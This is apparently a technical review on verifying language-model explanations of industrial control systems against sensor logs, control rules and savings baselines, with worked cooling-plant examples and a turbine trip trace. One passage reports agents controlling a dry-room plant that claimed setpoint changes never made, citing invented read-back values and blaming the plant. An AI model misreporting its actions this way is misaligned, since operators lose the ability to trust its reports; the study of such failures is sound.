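A person or language model grading an explanation can also be wrong. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) proposes grading against exact results from probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of each outcome from a complete mathematical model of the environment. If an explanation stated that turning left was the safest choice, a program could check this by calculating the risk of each alternative. Temperatures and flows in a cooling plant vary continuously, so engineers would usually have to simplify the plant to a limited number of states, and the results would be exact only for that simplified version.

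*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) includes a benchmark set in a more complicated environment, the open-world game Crafter. The benchmark uses a language model to score how faithfully explanations describe controllers trained to play the game.

Terra and colleagues test explanations by converting the text into explicit rules and letting those rules choose the actions. The rules performed satisfactorily on some tasks. This test can expose an explanation that is too vague or too wrong to act on. As with distilled models, though, good performance doesn't show that the rules choose the same actions as the policy.

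### Evidence from physical equipment

In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o to a laboratory rig at Texas A&M University. The rig imitates a small nuclear reactor, with four electric heaters in place of the fuel and three liquid loops to carry away the heat. The prompt combines labelled sensor readings with forecasts from a digital twin. The rig is much closer to a plant than Lunar Lander is, but GPT-4o describes the rig's state and does not explain a learned controller's decisions.

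Lim and colleagues report that GPT-4o cited sensor values correctly. They give no accuracy rate, but in the one prompt and reply they print in full, GPT-4o did copy the numbers correctly. Its interpretation of them was less reliable. The rig was switched off, and the operator had asked what would happen if demand rose to 1.89 kilowatts of electricity. The twin predicted heater temperatures of about 90 °C at that demand. GPT-4o compared this prediction with the current 26.65 °C and concluded that the heaters were "not operating at the required power level". It also diagnosed poor heat transfer between two of the loops. An operator could mistake these statements for reports of faults.

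The prompt probably contributed to the mistake because it labelled the forecasts as "expected" values. A label such as "forecast after the increase to 1.89 kW" would have been harder to misread.

The reply also repeats the twin's forecast that the rig would need 5.33 kilowatts of heating power; the true figure was 5.00. For the same case, the twin predicted only 1,096 watts of electricity, 42% less than the operator wanted. The prompt left this figure out, so GPT-4o could not warn that the predicted output fell short of the demand.

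Neubauer and colleagues found a similar gap between correct answers and correct reasoning in building systems. In one study that they reviewed, fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at naming faults in air-handling equipment from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but the model could still give the wrong cause for a correctly named fault. In another, a system's recommendations changed from run to run. Their review lists six recurring failure modes, and four of them affect the content of what a model produces:

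- brittle reasoning, such as a correct answer for the wrong reason
- program code that runs but contains a mistake, such as the wrong time lag
- building models that run but have incorrect floor areas or schedules
- explanations that are persuasive but wrong

The other two problems are slow responses and dependence on commercial models that can change without notice. According to the reviewers, standard measures such as accuracy and energy savings don't reveal the four content failures. Faulty code is also a risk in systems like TalkToAgent, where a language model writes part of the analysis.

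### Which causes would a better model remove?

Lu and colleagues read the models' reasoning for 50 steps of Mountain Car and counted the steps with each type of error:

| Type of error | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | 30 | 9 | 16 | 3 |
| Faulty logic | 19 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Misread the history | 18 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong physics | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
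| Wrong mathematics | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing information | 10 | 9 | 13 | 6 |

GPT-4o made no errors of logic, physics or mathematics in this small sample, and today's models are much stronger. Its most common problem was missing information, which in this task meant misjudging when the car had enough speed to climb the hill. The standard prompt included the equations of motion, so a better model, or one that could run a calculation, would probably get this right.

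Information that is absent from the prompt altogether, such as the previous setpoint in LC-Opt's reports, stays missing however good the model is.

Explanations can get numbers wrong because the model misreads them or because the prompt omits information needed to interpret them. Llama 3 8B read a position of −0.5729 as 0.5729. Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 also sometimes took "action 0" to mean no acceleration, although the prompt defined it as accelerating to the left. LC-Opt's reports may contain a similar mistake about tower action 0. Better models make fewer of these mistakes when the prompt includes the definition, but no model can convert a scaled setpoint to degrees if the prompt omits the permitted range.

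Models may not rely less on typical behaviour as they improve, because they also know more about what a good controller would do. Lu and colleagues noticed that the models, especially the larger ones, sometimes proposed better actions than the controller's own. This knowledge can help a model point out that an action is odd, but it does harm when the model uses it to give a conventional reason for an unconventional action. Average scores can hide this harm, since most actions in a representative sample are ordinary. Testers should therefore score unusual actions separately.

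The prompts and grading rules pressure models to give a reason for every action. Belouadah and colleagues used a model to criticise drafts and told it not to question the controller's action. Lu and colleagues told models to accept or reject an action even when uncertain. On the fidelity scale, "the reason is unknown" would score 0, the same as a wrong reason, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

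A different scoring rule would remove this incentive. Suppose a correct reason earns 1 point, "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong reason loses k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from giving a reason, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 4, it should give a reason only when it is more than 80% sure. The plant can set k according to the damage a wrong explanation could do. The rule works only if the model can estimate p well, so testers would also need to check how often it is right when it gives a reason.

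## How can a report be checked against logged sensor values?

A program can check most of the descriptive statements in a report by recomputing them from the plant's log. It needs no access to the controller and can catch a wrong unit or time that a busy operator would miss. The difficult parts are making each sentence precise enough to recompute and knowing when the log is wrong.

### From sentences to claims

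The check has five steps:

1. Split the report into single claims.
2. Label each claim by type.
3. Bind it to a sensor tag (the plant's name for one measuring point), a unit and a time window.
4. Recompute it from the log.
5. Mark it supported, contradicted or not checkable.

*TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyses time series, has a workable rule for splitting a report into claims. Each claim contains one fact, such as a number, date or direction, and the program skips headings and hedges. The benchmark stops at ten claims per report, but a plant should check every claim.

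A language model can split a report into individual claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. All but one matched the source text, and only three claims were missing. Another 13 of the extracted claims made no sense outside their original sentence. For example, a checker can't verify "it rose by 2 °C" without knowing what "it" refers to.

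The label determines what the program has to recompute:

| Type | Example | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "Flow was 20 kg/s" | The reading, in the same unit |
| Comparison | "Branch 3 got the most coolant" | Every value in the comparison |
| Trend | "The setpoint rose after the load fell" | Values before and after; order of events |
| Deviation | "Coolant was 0.7 °C below its setpoint" | Measurement minus setpoint at that time |
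| Efficiency | "The change saved 4 kWh" | Energy used, and a baseline |
| Cause | "Because the blades were cool" | Only the facts it cites and their order |
| Advice | "Lower the setpoint" | Only the facts it relies on |

Comparisons need their own label because a model can get both numbers right and still compare them wrongly. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasoning of two language models built for time series and found that the data supported only about half of the models' claims. One answer correctly gave two amplitudes as 14 and 7.29 but described the second as larger.

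Calculated quantities are another weak point. *FinGround* (2026), a checker for financial text, labels claims by type and gives much the same three verdicts. In a trial with analysts, it missed 27 errors, 56% of which involved calculations whose inputs were outside the data it had retrieved.

Binding, which means matching each value in the report to the logged signal it describes, is often the hardest step. A reported value of 29 °C could be a setpoint, a coolant temperature or a blade temperature. Neubauer and colleagues note that sensor names differ so much between manufacturers that engineers have to rebuild their analysis software for every building.

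In a Korean experiment, Joo and Kim (2026, *Narrow and Deep*) tested four open language models on nine tasks from the records of a dry-room plant, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In each task, the data suggested a plausible but wrong judgment. The models avoided this trap in about 6% of trials when given only controller addresses and raw integers. Providing tag names, units and quality flags raised the rate to 60.5%.

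Joo and Kim then added a text generated from an ontology, a structured record of the plant. The text described what each sensor measures, its known faults, how the machines affect one another and what operators had learned from past incidents. This raised the rate to 80.2%, with most of the gain in tasks whose answers were in the text. When the models had to search the plant's journal for the same lessons, they rarely looked them up. A checker should therefore take its bindings from a maintained record of this kind and load the relevant entries automatically.

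Checking a claim against the log requires the right time window as much as the right sensor tag. A reading of 29 °C at 16:00 does not support a claim about the temperature at 14:00. *TSVer* (2025), a benchmark for checking claims against time series, requires the model to choose the relevant series and time ranges before giving a verdict.

Conventional software should do the recomputing, but it can also make mistakes. *Flash-Fusion* (2025) gives the example of a program that looks for episodes of slow heartbeat. The program can run without an error message and still use the wrong sampling rate, or average over a whole day and hide the short episodes. The checker should save the tags, time window and formula used for each verdict so that an engineer can inspect them.

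### Deviations, limits and savings

To recompute a deviation, e(t) = y(t) − s(t), the program must use the setpoint s that applied when the sensor took the measurement y. Subtracting the present setpoint from an older measurement gives the wrong deviation if the setpoint has changed since then.

The share of time within limits is

share = Σ Δtᵢ · 1[L ≤ yᵢ ≤ U] / Σ Δtᵢ

where Δtᵢ is the time that reading i covers, L and U are the limits, and 1[…] equals 1 if the reading is within them and 0 if not. Suppose three readings of 39, 41 and 39 °C cover one, eight and one minutes. Two thirds of the readings are below a 40 °C limit, but the temperature was below it only 20% of the time.

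Energy use is the sum of power multiplied by time, Σ PᵢΔtᵢ. A saving is harder to establish because no meter can record energy that the plant didn't use. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, a review draft of an international protocol for verifying savings, compares actual use with what the plant would have used under the same conditions without the change. The US Department of Energy's guide, by Rockwell, Walker and colleagues (2024), *M&V Guidelines*, lists this protocol among the documents that set out industry best practice. For cooling towers, the calculation could be

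saving = Σ [P̂(Lᵢ, Wᵢ) − Pᵢ] Δtᵢ

Here L is the heat load, W is the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, and P̂ is the power the towers would have drawn before the change at that load and in that weather. An engineer fits the formula for P̂ to earlier data. Without this adjustment, a drop in power caused by a cool afternoon or an idle computer would count as a saving. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *M&V Focus Issue #2* (2018) calls it a mistake to compare unadjusted utility bills for the same reason.

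The protocol has several other rules that apply to a cooling plant:

- The baseline data should cover a full operating cycle, from maximum to minimum consumption, and come from just before the change.
- If something normally fixed changes, such as the number of towers, an engineer must calculate a separate adjustment.
- The calculation should include or estimate effects on other equipment, such as the pumps.
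- A calibrated simulation can replace missing baseline data. A digital twin could serve if its energy predictions match the meters.

### A worked illustration

The following log, report and baseline are invented. Each reading stands for the ten minutes after it.

| Time | Coolant setpoint (°C) | Coolant (°C) | Hottest blade (°C) | Flow (kg/s) | Heat load (kW) | Wet-bulb (°C) | Tower power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
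| 14:00 | 27 | 27.0 | 39.0 | 20 | 530 | 18 | 58 |
| 14:10 | 29 | 27.4 | 39.4 | 20 | 530 | 18 | 56 |
| 14:20 | 29 | 28.3 | 40.3 | 20 | 530 | 18 | 53 |
| 14:30 | 29 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 20 | 470 | 18 | 49 |
| 14:40 | 29 | 29.0 | 39.6 | 20 | 470 | 18 | 48 |
| 14:50 | 29 | 29.0 | 39.6 | 20 | 470 | 18 | 48 |

The blades have a limit of 40 °C. An engineer has fitted the baseline P̂ = 0.08L + 2W − 20, in kilowatts, to data from earlier weeks with the setpoint at 27 °C. During the same hour yesterday, the heat load L was 600 kW, the wet-bulb temperature W was 20 °C, and the towers used 68 kWh.

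A language model writes this report:

> Coolant flow was steady at 20 litres a minute. After the heat load fell, the controller raised the coolant setpoint from 27 to 29 °C. At 14:20 the coolant was 0.7 °C below its setpoint, and the hottest blade was within its limit for 83% of the hour. The change saved 16 kWh of tower energy. The controller made the change because the outdoor air was cool.

The five sentences contain eight claims:

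| Claim | Type | Result from the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow was steady | Trend | 20 kg/s in every reading | Supported |
| Flow was 20 litres a minute | Value | 20 kg/s is about 1,200 litres a minute | Contradicted: wrong unit |
| Setpoint rose from 27 to 29 °C | Trend | 27 °C at 14:00, 29 °C at 14:10 | Supported |
| Heat load fell first | Trend | It fell after 14:20 | Contradicted: wrong timing |
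| Coolant was 0.7 °C below setpoint | Deviation | 28.3 − 29 = −0.7 °C | Supported |
| Blade was within its limit 83% of the time | Deviation | 50 of 60 minutes | Supported |
| Change saved 16 kWh | Efficiency | 56 − 52 = 4 kWh | Contradicted: wrong baseline |
| Cool air caused the change | Cause | Wet-bulb was 18 °C throughout | Not checkable |

A search for matching numbers would miss all three errors. The log does contain a flow of 20, and the heat load did fall. The 16 kWh is the correct difference between yesterday's 68 kWh and today's 52 kWh, but yesterday was hotter and had a higher load. For today's average load and weather, the baseline is 0.08 × 500 + 2 × 18 − 20 = 56 kW, or 56 kWh over the hour. The lower load accounts for 8 of the 16 kWh and the cooler air for another 4 kWh, which leaves 4 kWh for the new setpoint.

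Even the 4 kWh saving is uncertain. If the baseline formula is typically wrong by 3 kWh in a single hour, most of the saving could be error. The model could safely have written that the towers used 16 kWh less than in the same hour yesterday.

The timing error also matters because a reader would conclude that the controller had responded to a lower heat load, when it had allowed warmer coolant while the load was still high.

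### When the log is wrong

A log can mislead in several ways. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, a study from November 2026, separates three causes of an unexpected reading. The process may have changed, the instrument may be failing, or the value may have become corrupted on the data path, which is the chain of equipment and software between the sensor and the monitoring system. The detectors for telling these apart come from Klymenko's *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026), which lists the typical signs:

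| Cause | Signs in the readings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Process change | A shift or ramp no faster than the process can move; normal noise | Operate the plant accordingly |
| Instrument fault | A sudden offset, slow drift, growing noise, or a stuck or capped value | Maintain the sensor |
| Data-path corruption | Isolated spikes, zeros, gaps, or exact repeats of earlier data | Repair the path; distrust that stretch of data |

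Readings from one sensor aren't always enough to tell these causes apart. A reading is the true value plus the sensor's bias plus noise, so a climb of 0.1 °C a minute looks the same whether the coolant is warming or the bias is growing. In simulated tests, the detectors correctly attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts they detected to the instrument. When a second sensor measured how fast the true value was changing, they correctly attributed 198 of 213. The share of all detected events attributed to the correct cause rose from 91.2% to 99.0%.

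Detection is harder on real signals. Without a second sensor, the detectors found 80.8% of events in recordings from a water-circulation rig with artificial faults added, and named the right cause for 84.5% of those. They also raised 3.6 false alarms an hour.

In a cooling plant, the heat equation can be used to check sensor readings against each other. In the invented log, 530 kW of heat should warm 20 kg/s of water by about 6.3 °C. If the temperature sensors showed a rise of only 3 °C under steady conditions, at least one of the readings would be wrong, though this check wouldn't show which. Claims that depend on those readings should then be marked "not checkable".

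Some sensor faults are known only at the plant. At Joo and Kim's plant, one dew-point sensor reads high, and the relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly operates. A checker without this information could mark a false statement as supported.

Compression can hide short events. Plant archives often save a new value only when it differs from the last saved one by a set amount. With a threshold of 0.5 °C, an archive could keep showing 39.9 °C while a blade peaked at 40.3 °C, and the checker would find no breach of the limit. Compression can also make a healthy sensor look stuck. Klymenko's detectors switch off their test for repeated values on signals that move in coarse steps. This is one reason they found only 62.5% of stuck values in the recorded signals, compared with 99.6% in simulation.

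Delayed records can make it unclear which event came first. In the illustration, the setpoint had changed by 14:10 and the heat load fell after 14:20, so the verdict holds unless the load readings arrive more than ten minutes late. Sensors also record at different intervals, as they do on Frontier, so a checker needs to allow for the gaps when deciding the order of events.

A log may also record a command that never reached the equipment. Suppose a controller requests 29 °C, but a safety limit reduces this to 28 °C and the coolant settles there. The coolant is 1 °C below the requested temperature, which might suggest a faulty valve, even though it matches the accepted setpoint. The log needs to include both the requested and accepted setpoints under separate tags.

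Joo and Kim's live tests show how often this can happen. The researchers let language-model agents change setpoints in the dry-room plant through a safety layer, a program that checks every command, writes the permitted ones, reads the values back and records the outcome. The layer refused 25 of 61 commands, 15 because the agent named a setpoint it wasn't allowed to change and 10 because the change was too large.

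In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that never happened. In one run, the open model GLM-5.2 issued no command for more than three hours but reported five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. When it detected that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant.

Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims lacked support in the data it had at the time. For gpt-5.6-sol, which took fresh readings before every answer, the range was 4% to 19%. The agents brought the temperature or dew point into its target range in 12 of the 14 runs, so an agent can control well and still report inaccurately. The record of what happened should therefore come from the safety layer's log rather than the agent's description.

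### Checking the text or restricting the model

A plant can let a model write freely and check the text afterwards, or it can have a program compute the evidence first and use the model only to put it into words. Checking afterwards works for any report, but the checker has to work out what each sentence means. If the evidence is computed first, the values supplied to the model are already known, but the report can't cover anything the program didn't calculate.

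Klymenko's November study uses precomputed evidence. The detectors decide the cause of an unusual reading, and a small language model explains their decision. A program accepts the explanation only if it passes six rules:

- It has the required format.
- It names the cause that the detectors chose.
- Every number in it occurs in the evidence.
- The next check it recommends fits the cause.
- It asserts no other cause.
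- It has at most 80 words.

If an explanation fails, the operator sees a fixed template instead. The number rule allows rounding, so a number x with d decimal places passes if the evidence contains a number a such that |x − a| ≤ ½ · 10⁻ᵈ. For example, "4.2" passes if the evidence contains 4.23.

Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed. Klymenko then rated 50 of the accepted ones by hand and found 46 faithful to the evidence. Three of the other four described growing noise as a bias. Two explanations also said that a value was stuck for 40 seconds, but in the evidence that number was the time the detectors took to reach a decision. An explanation that gave "20 litres a minute" would pass the same rule.

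*Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for financial trading, partly closes this gap. Each number must refer to the field or run it came from, and a matching value from another run doesn't count. Files that the model wrote don't count as evidence either, because the model could save a false number to a file and then cite that file. These checks don't guarantee that every unit is right. A plant could also have the model write a placeholder, such as a tag and a time, which a program replaces with the value and its unit.

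Good evidence supports leaving the diagnosis to the detectors. Klymenko also gave four models the detectors' evidence without the verdict and asked them for the cause. The models were right in 47 to 59% of 260 incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. They were right in 5 to 41% when given only the raw readings. All four were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the best current models would probably do better.

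Restricting the model has drawbacks, though. In 26 incidents the detectors chose the wrong cause, and every accepted explanation repeated it. Many explanations were also too vague to be very useful. Only 14% of the smallest model's explanations included a measurement from the evidence, compared with 65% of the largest model's.

*Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) describes a system that looks for attacks on industrial plants. A program tests physical rules, for example that opening a valve should increase the flow, and numbers each violation. When violations persist, GPT-5-mini explains them and cites them by number, so an operator can look up the rule behind each statement.

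On HAI, a data set from an industrial test facility, the program detected 35 to 80% of the attacks in each of five files, with 20 false alarms in total. A standard learned detector found nearly all the attacks but raised more than 300 false alarms. On BATADAL, which covers a water network, the program found 60% of attacks with 21 false alarms. Adding the language model barely changed detection, as the team intended.

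Kampourakis and colleagues judged the explanations only qualitatively. In their printed example, GPT-5-mini's explanation cites a mismatch between flow and tank level and another between an actuator and its expected state, and suggests a possible attack. The log can confirm both mismatches but not that an attack caused them, because a stuck valve might produce them too.

For a routine shift report, it seems better to compute the evidence beforehand and then check the finished text. Free-form answers to operators' questions will depend more on that check.

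### Correct numbers, false reasons

LC-Opt's reports contained few copying errors but many doubtful interpretations, and a study of education data from August 2026 measured a similar gap. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small model to estimate how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a student's chance of going to college, and to explain the estimate. Their audit has four layers, which would carry over to a plant roughly as follows:

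| Layer | Education study | Possible equivalent in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Every number is traceable and the sums are right | Values and calculations match the log |
| Factors | The cited factors really matter | The cited inputs really affect the controller's action |
| Decision | The recommendation is correct | The advice suits the state of the plant |
| Harm | The model doesn't recommend a course that would hurt the student | The advice wouldn't overheat the equipment |

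On data from 1,834 real students, 98.8% of the explanations passed the audit of their text, and none contained an invented quantity. Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true factors. When the small model learned from perfect estimates, it never cited an irrelevant factor. When it learned from a realistic statistical estimator, about 26% of the factors it cited were irrelevant, yet 99.8% of its explanations still passed the check on numbers. Most of these mistakes came from the estimator, and the language model repeated them. In simulations where the intervention harmed only a few people, the model recommended it to all of the people it harmed.

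Checking a report against the log verifies only its numbers. If someone corrected the unit, the timing and the saving in the invented report, the explanation in its last sentence, that cool outdoor air caused the change, would remain unchecked. The wet-bulb temperature was the same before and after the setpoint rose, so it can't explain the change by itself, but it may have influenced the controller together with another input. Only rerunning the policy can establish whether it did, as with any claim about a controller's reasons.

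## How can a report be checked against control logic and objectives?

When a controller follows written rules, a program can recompute both the action and the reason for it. The program runs the rules on the logged inputs and records which condition applied. If a report gives a different reason, the report is wrong. A learned policy has no such rules, but engineers write its training reward and the limits around it, and these can rule out some of the reasons that language models give for its actions.

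### Working through a small rule

LC-Opt's rule-based baseline sets the coolant temperature by a method called trim and respond. To trim is to nudge the setpoint in the direction that saves energy, which for coolant is upward. To respond is to move it back when the equipment needs more cooling. Naug and colleagues print the full procedure, which runs every two to five minutes. Each cabinet first generates a number of cooling requests:

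- three if it has been above a critical temperature for two minutes
- two if it has been above a lower, warning temperature for two minutes
- one if its servers are more than 85% utilised and getting warmer
- none otherwise

The controller adds up the requests from all the cabinets. If there are none, it raises the setpoint by 0.1 °C. If there are two or more, it lowers the setpoint by 0.3 °C per request. A single request leaves the setpoint where it is. The controller then applies a lower limit of 18 °C and an upper limit of 30 °C. Starting from 24.0 °C, the rule gives:

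| Requests | One way they can arise | Calculation | New setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No cabinet is hot, or busy and warming | 24.0 + 0.1 | 24.1 °C |
| 1 | One cabinet is busy and warming | No change | 24.0 °C |
| 2 | One cabinet is above the warning temperature | 24.0 − 2 × 0.3 | 23.4 °C |
| 3 | One cabinet is above the critical temperature | 24.0 − 3 × 0.3 | 23.1 °C |
| 15 | Five cabinets are above the critical temperature | 24.0 − 15 × 0.3 | 19.5 °C |

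Suppose the request total is one, and a language model writes: "The controller held the coolant at 24.0 °C because server temperatures were stable and no extra cooling was needed." The 24.0 °C matches the log, but both parts of the reason are false. A total of one can only come from a busy cabinet that is getting warmer, so temperatures were not all stable. If no cabinet had needed cooling, the setpoint would have risen to 24.1 °C. The controller held the setpoint because one request is enough to stop it rising but too few to lower it.

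An unchanged setpoint can also mean that the controller has reached a limit. At 30 °C it can't trim any further by raising the setpoint, and at 18 °C it can't respond by lowering it, even if every cabinet is overheating. A report that described the setpoint as "holding steady" while the cabinets overheated would hide an emergency.

The order of the tests matters too. A cabinet above its critical temperature may also be heavily used, but the procedure stops at the first test that applies, without checking utilisation. If a report lists "high temperatures and heavy load" as reasons, it describes the cabinet correctly but is wrong to include the load, which did not affect the result.

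The reason for the coolant's temperature can be hours old. After the drop to 19.5 °C in the last row, the controller needs 45 trims to return to 24.0 °C, which takes between an hour and a half and almost four hours if no more requests arrive. If an operator asks during that time why the coolant is so cold, the explanation needs to mention the earlier requests, because the current readings may look normal.

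### The plant's own version of the rule

A language model that can state the published standard correctly may still get a plant's rule wrong. LC-Opt's baseline adapts trim and respond from Guideline 36, whose version subtracts a number of "ignored" requests before responding. ASHRAE (2019) also changed how that version combines the two adjustments. Under the old wording, the controller trimmed at every step and could respond in the same step, so the adjustments could cancel out and leave the setpoint stuck. Under the new wording, it either trims or responds at each step.

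The table applies LC-Opt's step sizes to all three versions, starting from 24.0 °C. It assumes that the guideline's versions ignore one request, so that all three start to respond at two requests.

| Requests | LC-Opt | Guideline since 2019 | Guideline before 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.1 °C | 24.1 °C | 24.1 °C |
| 1 | 24.0 °C | 24.1 °C | 24.1 °C |
| 2 | 23.4 °C | 23.7 °C | 23.8 °C |
| 3 | 23.1 °C | 23.4 °C | 23.5 °C |

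The guideline also caps the response in any one step, whereas LC-Opt's rule has no cap apart from the 18 °C limit. A checker also can't assume a standard number of ignored requests. ASHRAE (2024) replaced the fixed default with directions for choosing a number for each application, because a single value doesn't suit many applications.

Even a plant's own documents can be ambiguous. LC-Opt's tower rule creates a request when the coolant setpoint falls to 1.05 times its minimum, or 18.9 °C. According to a comment beside the printed procedure, the request should last until the setpoint passes 1.15 times the minimum, or 20.7 °C, but the steps cancel it as soon as the setpoint is above 18.9 °C. If the coolant setpoint has climbed back to 20.0 °C, the tower setpoint should fall by 0.3 °C according to the comment but rise by 0.1 °C according to the steps. The threshold also depends on the temperature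 unit. LC-Opt's raw temperatures are in kelvin, and 1.05 times the minimum of 291.15 K is 305.7 K, or 32.6 °C. The coolant setpoint can never exceed 30 °C, so a program that calculated the threshold in kelvin would keep the request on permanently. A checker therefore has to run the code that the plant runs, with the same units and settings.

The tower rule can raise the tower setpoint when the cabinets need as much cooling as they can get. The rule sets a target of 3.5 °C above the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, and if the setpoint falls more than 0.5 °C below that target, the controller resets it to the target. Suppose the wet-bulb temperature is 20 °C, which makes the target 23.5 °C, and the setpoint is 23.2 °C. An active request lowers the setpoint to 22.9 °C, which is more than 0.5 °C below the target, so the controller resets it to 23.5 °C, 0.3 °C higher than before the request. Most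 readers would accept a report that attributed the rise to falling demand, and only the rule shows that the weather caused it.

### Tracing a trip through a power plant

Real plants have far too much control logic to work through by hand. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a system that the equipment maker GE Vernova has installed at two gas power plants. Engineers use it to investigate alarms and trips, which are automatic emergency shutdowns. It runs on a single server at each site because the plants don't allow operating data to leave. It can read from the alarm server and the data archive but can't send commands.

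The controllers in these plants run networks of function blocks, usually every few tens of milliseconds. A block is a small operation, such as a comparison, a timer or a logical formula. Signals carry the output of one block to the inputs of others. When a protection signal becomes true, the controller trips the turbine.

To find out what can cause a trip, an engineer finds the block that produces the protection signal, then the signals that feed that block, then the blocks that produce those signals, and so on. This can take a senior engineer hours. The GE Vernova system does it by searching a graph whose nodes are blocks and signals and whose edges are the connections between them. A program builds the graph from a table that the plant's engineering software exports, with one row for each input or output of a block. For a plant with seven controllers, the table has 812,547 rows and the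 graph has 221,406 nodes. Building the graph takes less than 30 seconds on a laptop, so engineers can rebuild it whenever the control logic changes. To explain an old trip, they would need the version of the logic that was running at the time.

The system accepts eight types of query. Four look up a block, a signal, the blocks that produce a signal or the blocks that use it. The other four trace upstream, trace downstream, find a path between two points or retrieve a section of the graph. Simple wording rules recognise common requests, such as "what drives" a signal, and a language model classifies the rest. Ordinary code then runs the search, and the language model explains the result but cannot alter the graph that the user sees.

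If a question fits none of the eight types, the system is supposed to decline it. It also stops if it can't find a name, and asks the user to choose if a name is ambiguous. Names are easily ambiguous, since RUNG_1 alone occurs in more than 150 places in one turbine controller.

Each search has limits, including a maximum depth of ten hops. Tracing back one signal takes two hops, so a trace reaches at most five blocks back. The system records whether a limit cut the search short. A report should include this information, because the claim "these are the only possible causes" is unsupported if the search stopped early.

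### Two designs that GE Vernova abandoned

Fu and Gabriel first tried to build the graph from a 6,979-page PDF of the control logic, which engineers routinely exchanged. They gave each page to a model that can read images. Results from individual pages looked plausible, and on a sample of 100 pages, Qwen 3.5 copied 75% of the formulas exactly. That share fell to 36% over the whole document. Only about half of the connections it extracted were real (precision 0.51).

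The errors included missing NOT operators, which reverse a condition, and lost connections between pages. About 65% of the pages contained no diagram, but the model still extracted blocks and signals from them. The job took 3.1 hours on four high-end GPUs. The team later learned from the plant's controls engineers that the engineering software could export the structure directly. Loading that export for the same controller takes less than ten seconds.

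In the second abandoned design, a language-model agent decided which searches to run and when to stop. The team compared it with the fixed searches on 40 questions, asking each one three times:

| | Agent plans the search | Fixed searches |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Median time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Average text processed, in tokens (word fragments) | 24,000 | 1,200 |
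| Overlap between the nodes found in repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The agent made between 0 and 31 graph searches per question, so it sometimes answered without looking at the control logic. The last row is probably the most important for a checker, because two engineers who ask the same question about a trip should get the same evidence.

The 94% is less reliable than the other figures. A language model graded the answers against reference texts that software had generated, and nobody reviewed them independently. The questions came from templates and concerned the logic around a single alarm. They all fitted the eight query types, so the test did not measure how often the system declines questions it should. Fu and Gabriel have also not measured whether the system helps operators respond faster.

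### Possible causes and actual causes

Control logic shows what could cause a trip, and runtime data show what did. Fu and Gabriel demonstrate this with a trip from October 2025 that involved a compressor bleed valve, which lets air out of the turbine's compressor. The backward trace led to this formula:

(A + D) · ~B · C

where + means OR, · means AND and ~ means NOT. Input A is true when the valve's position deviates from its command. The archived data showed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so A was the likely trigger. Fu and Gabriel conclude that the valve had not moved. A stuck position sensor could produce the same readings, though, so the data explain why the controller tripped the turbine better than they explain what was wrong with the valve.

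Input D is the formula's own previous output, so once the formula becomes true, D keeps it true even if the valve returns to its commanded position and A becomes false. An engineer who looks at the signals a minute later might find no deviation and conclude that something else caused the trip. But D starts out false, so A must have been true when the formula first became true. The logic doesn't show which input changed last, however. The valve might have been out of position for some time before B became false or C became true, and the engineer can determine the order only from the log.

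The language model's printed answer about this signal gets the formula right, but some of its descriptions look wrong. It calls the input L14HT a "high-temperature condition" and describes signals such as TNK14HS2_SEL and TNK14HR1 as "tank level and pressure indicators". In *Getting a better understanding of gas turbine control*, a thread on an engineers' forum, the related signal L14HS indicates that a turbine has reached operating speed, usually about 95% of full speed. In the same thread, TNH means turbine speed and K marks fixed settings, such as the speed threshold K60RB. So L14HT is probably another speed signal, and TNK14HR1 is probably a speed setting.

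An operator who believed the printed answer might go looking for a temperature problem that doesn't exist. The model's evidence about the connections was exact, but the model seems to have guessed what some of the names meant. A checker should therefore compare every signal description with the plant's own list. That list may also be misleading. One engineer in the forum thread found many signals whose descriptions began with "startup check stop" although the signals seemed unrelated to startup checks.

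The thread also shows why general knowledge of turbines isn't enough. Some older logic, designed for sites without staff, restarts a turbine automatically after a failed start. According to an experienced contributor, the manufacturer left it in the software for staffed plants too, where it has startled operators who were still working out why the first start had failed. A language model that relied on normal practice might attribute the second start to an operator.

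### Narratives from cause-and-effect tables

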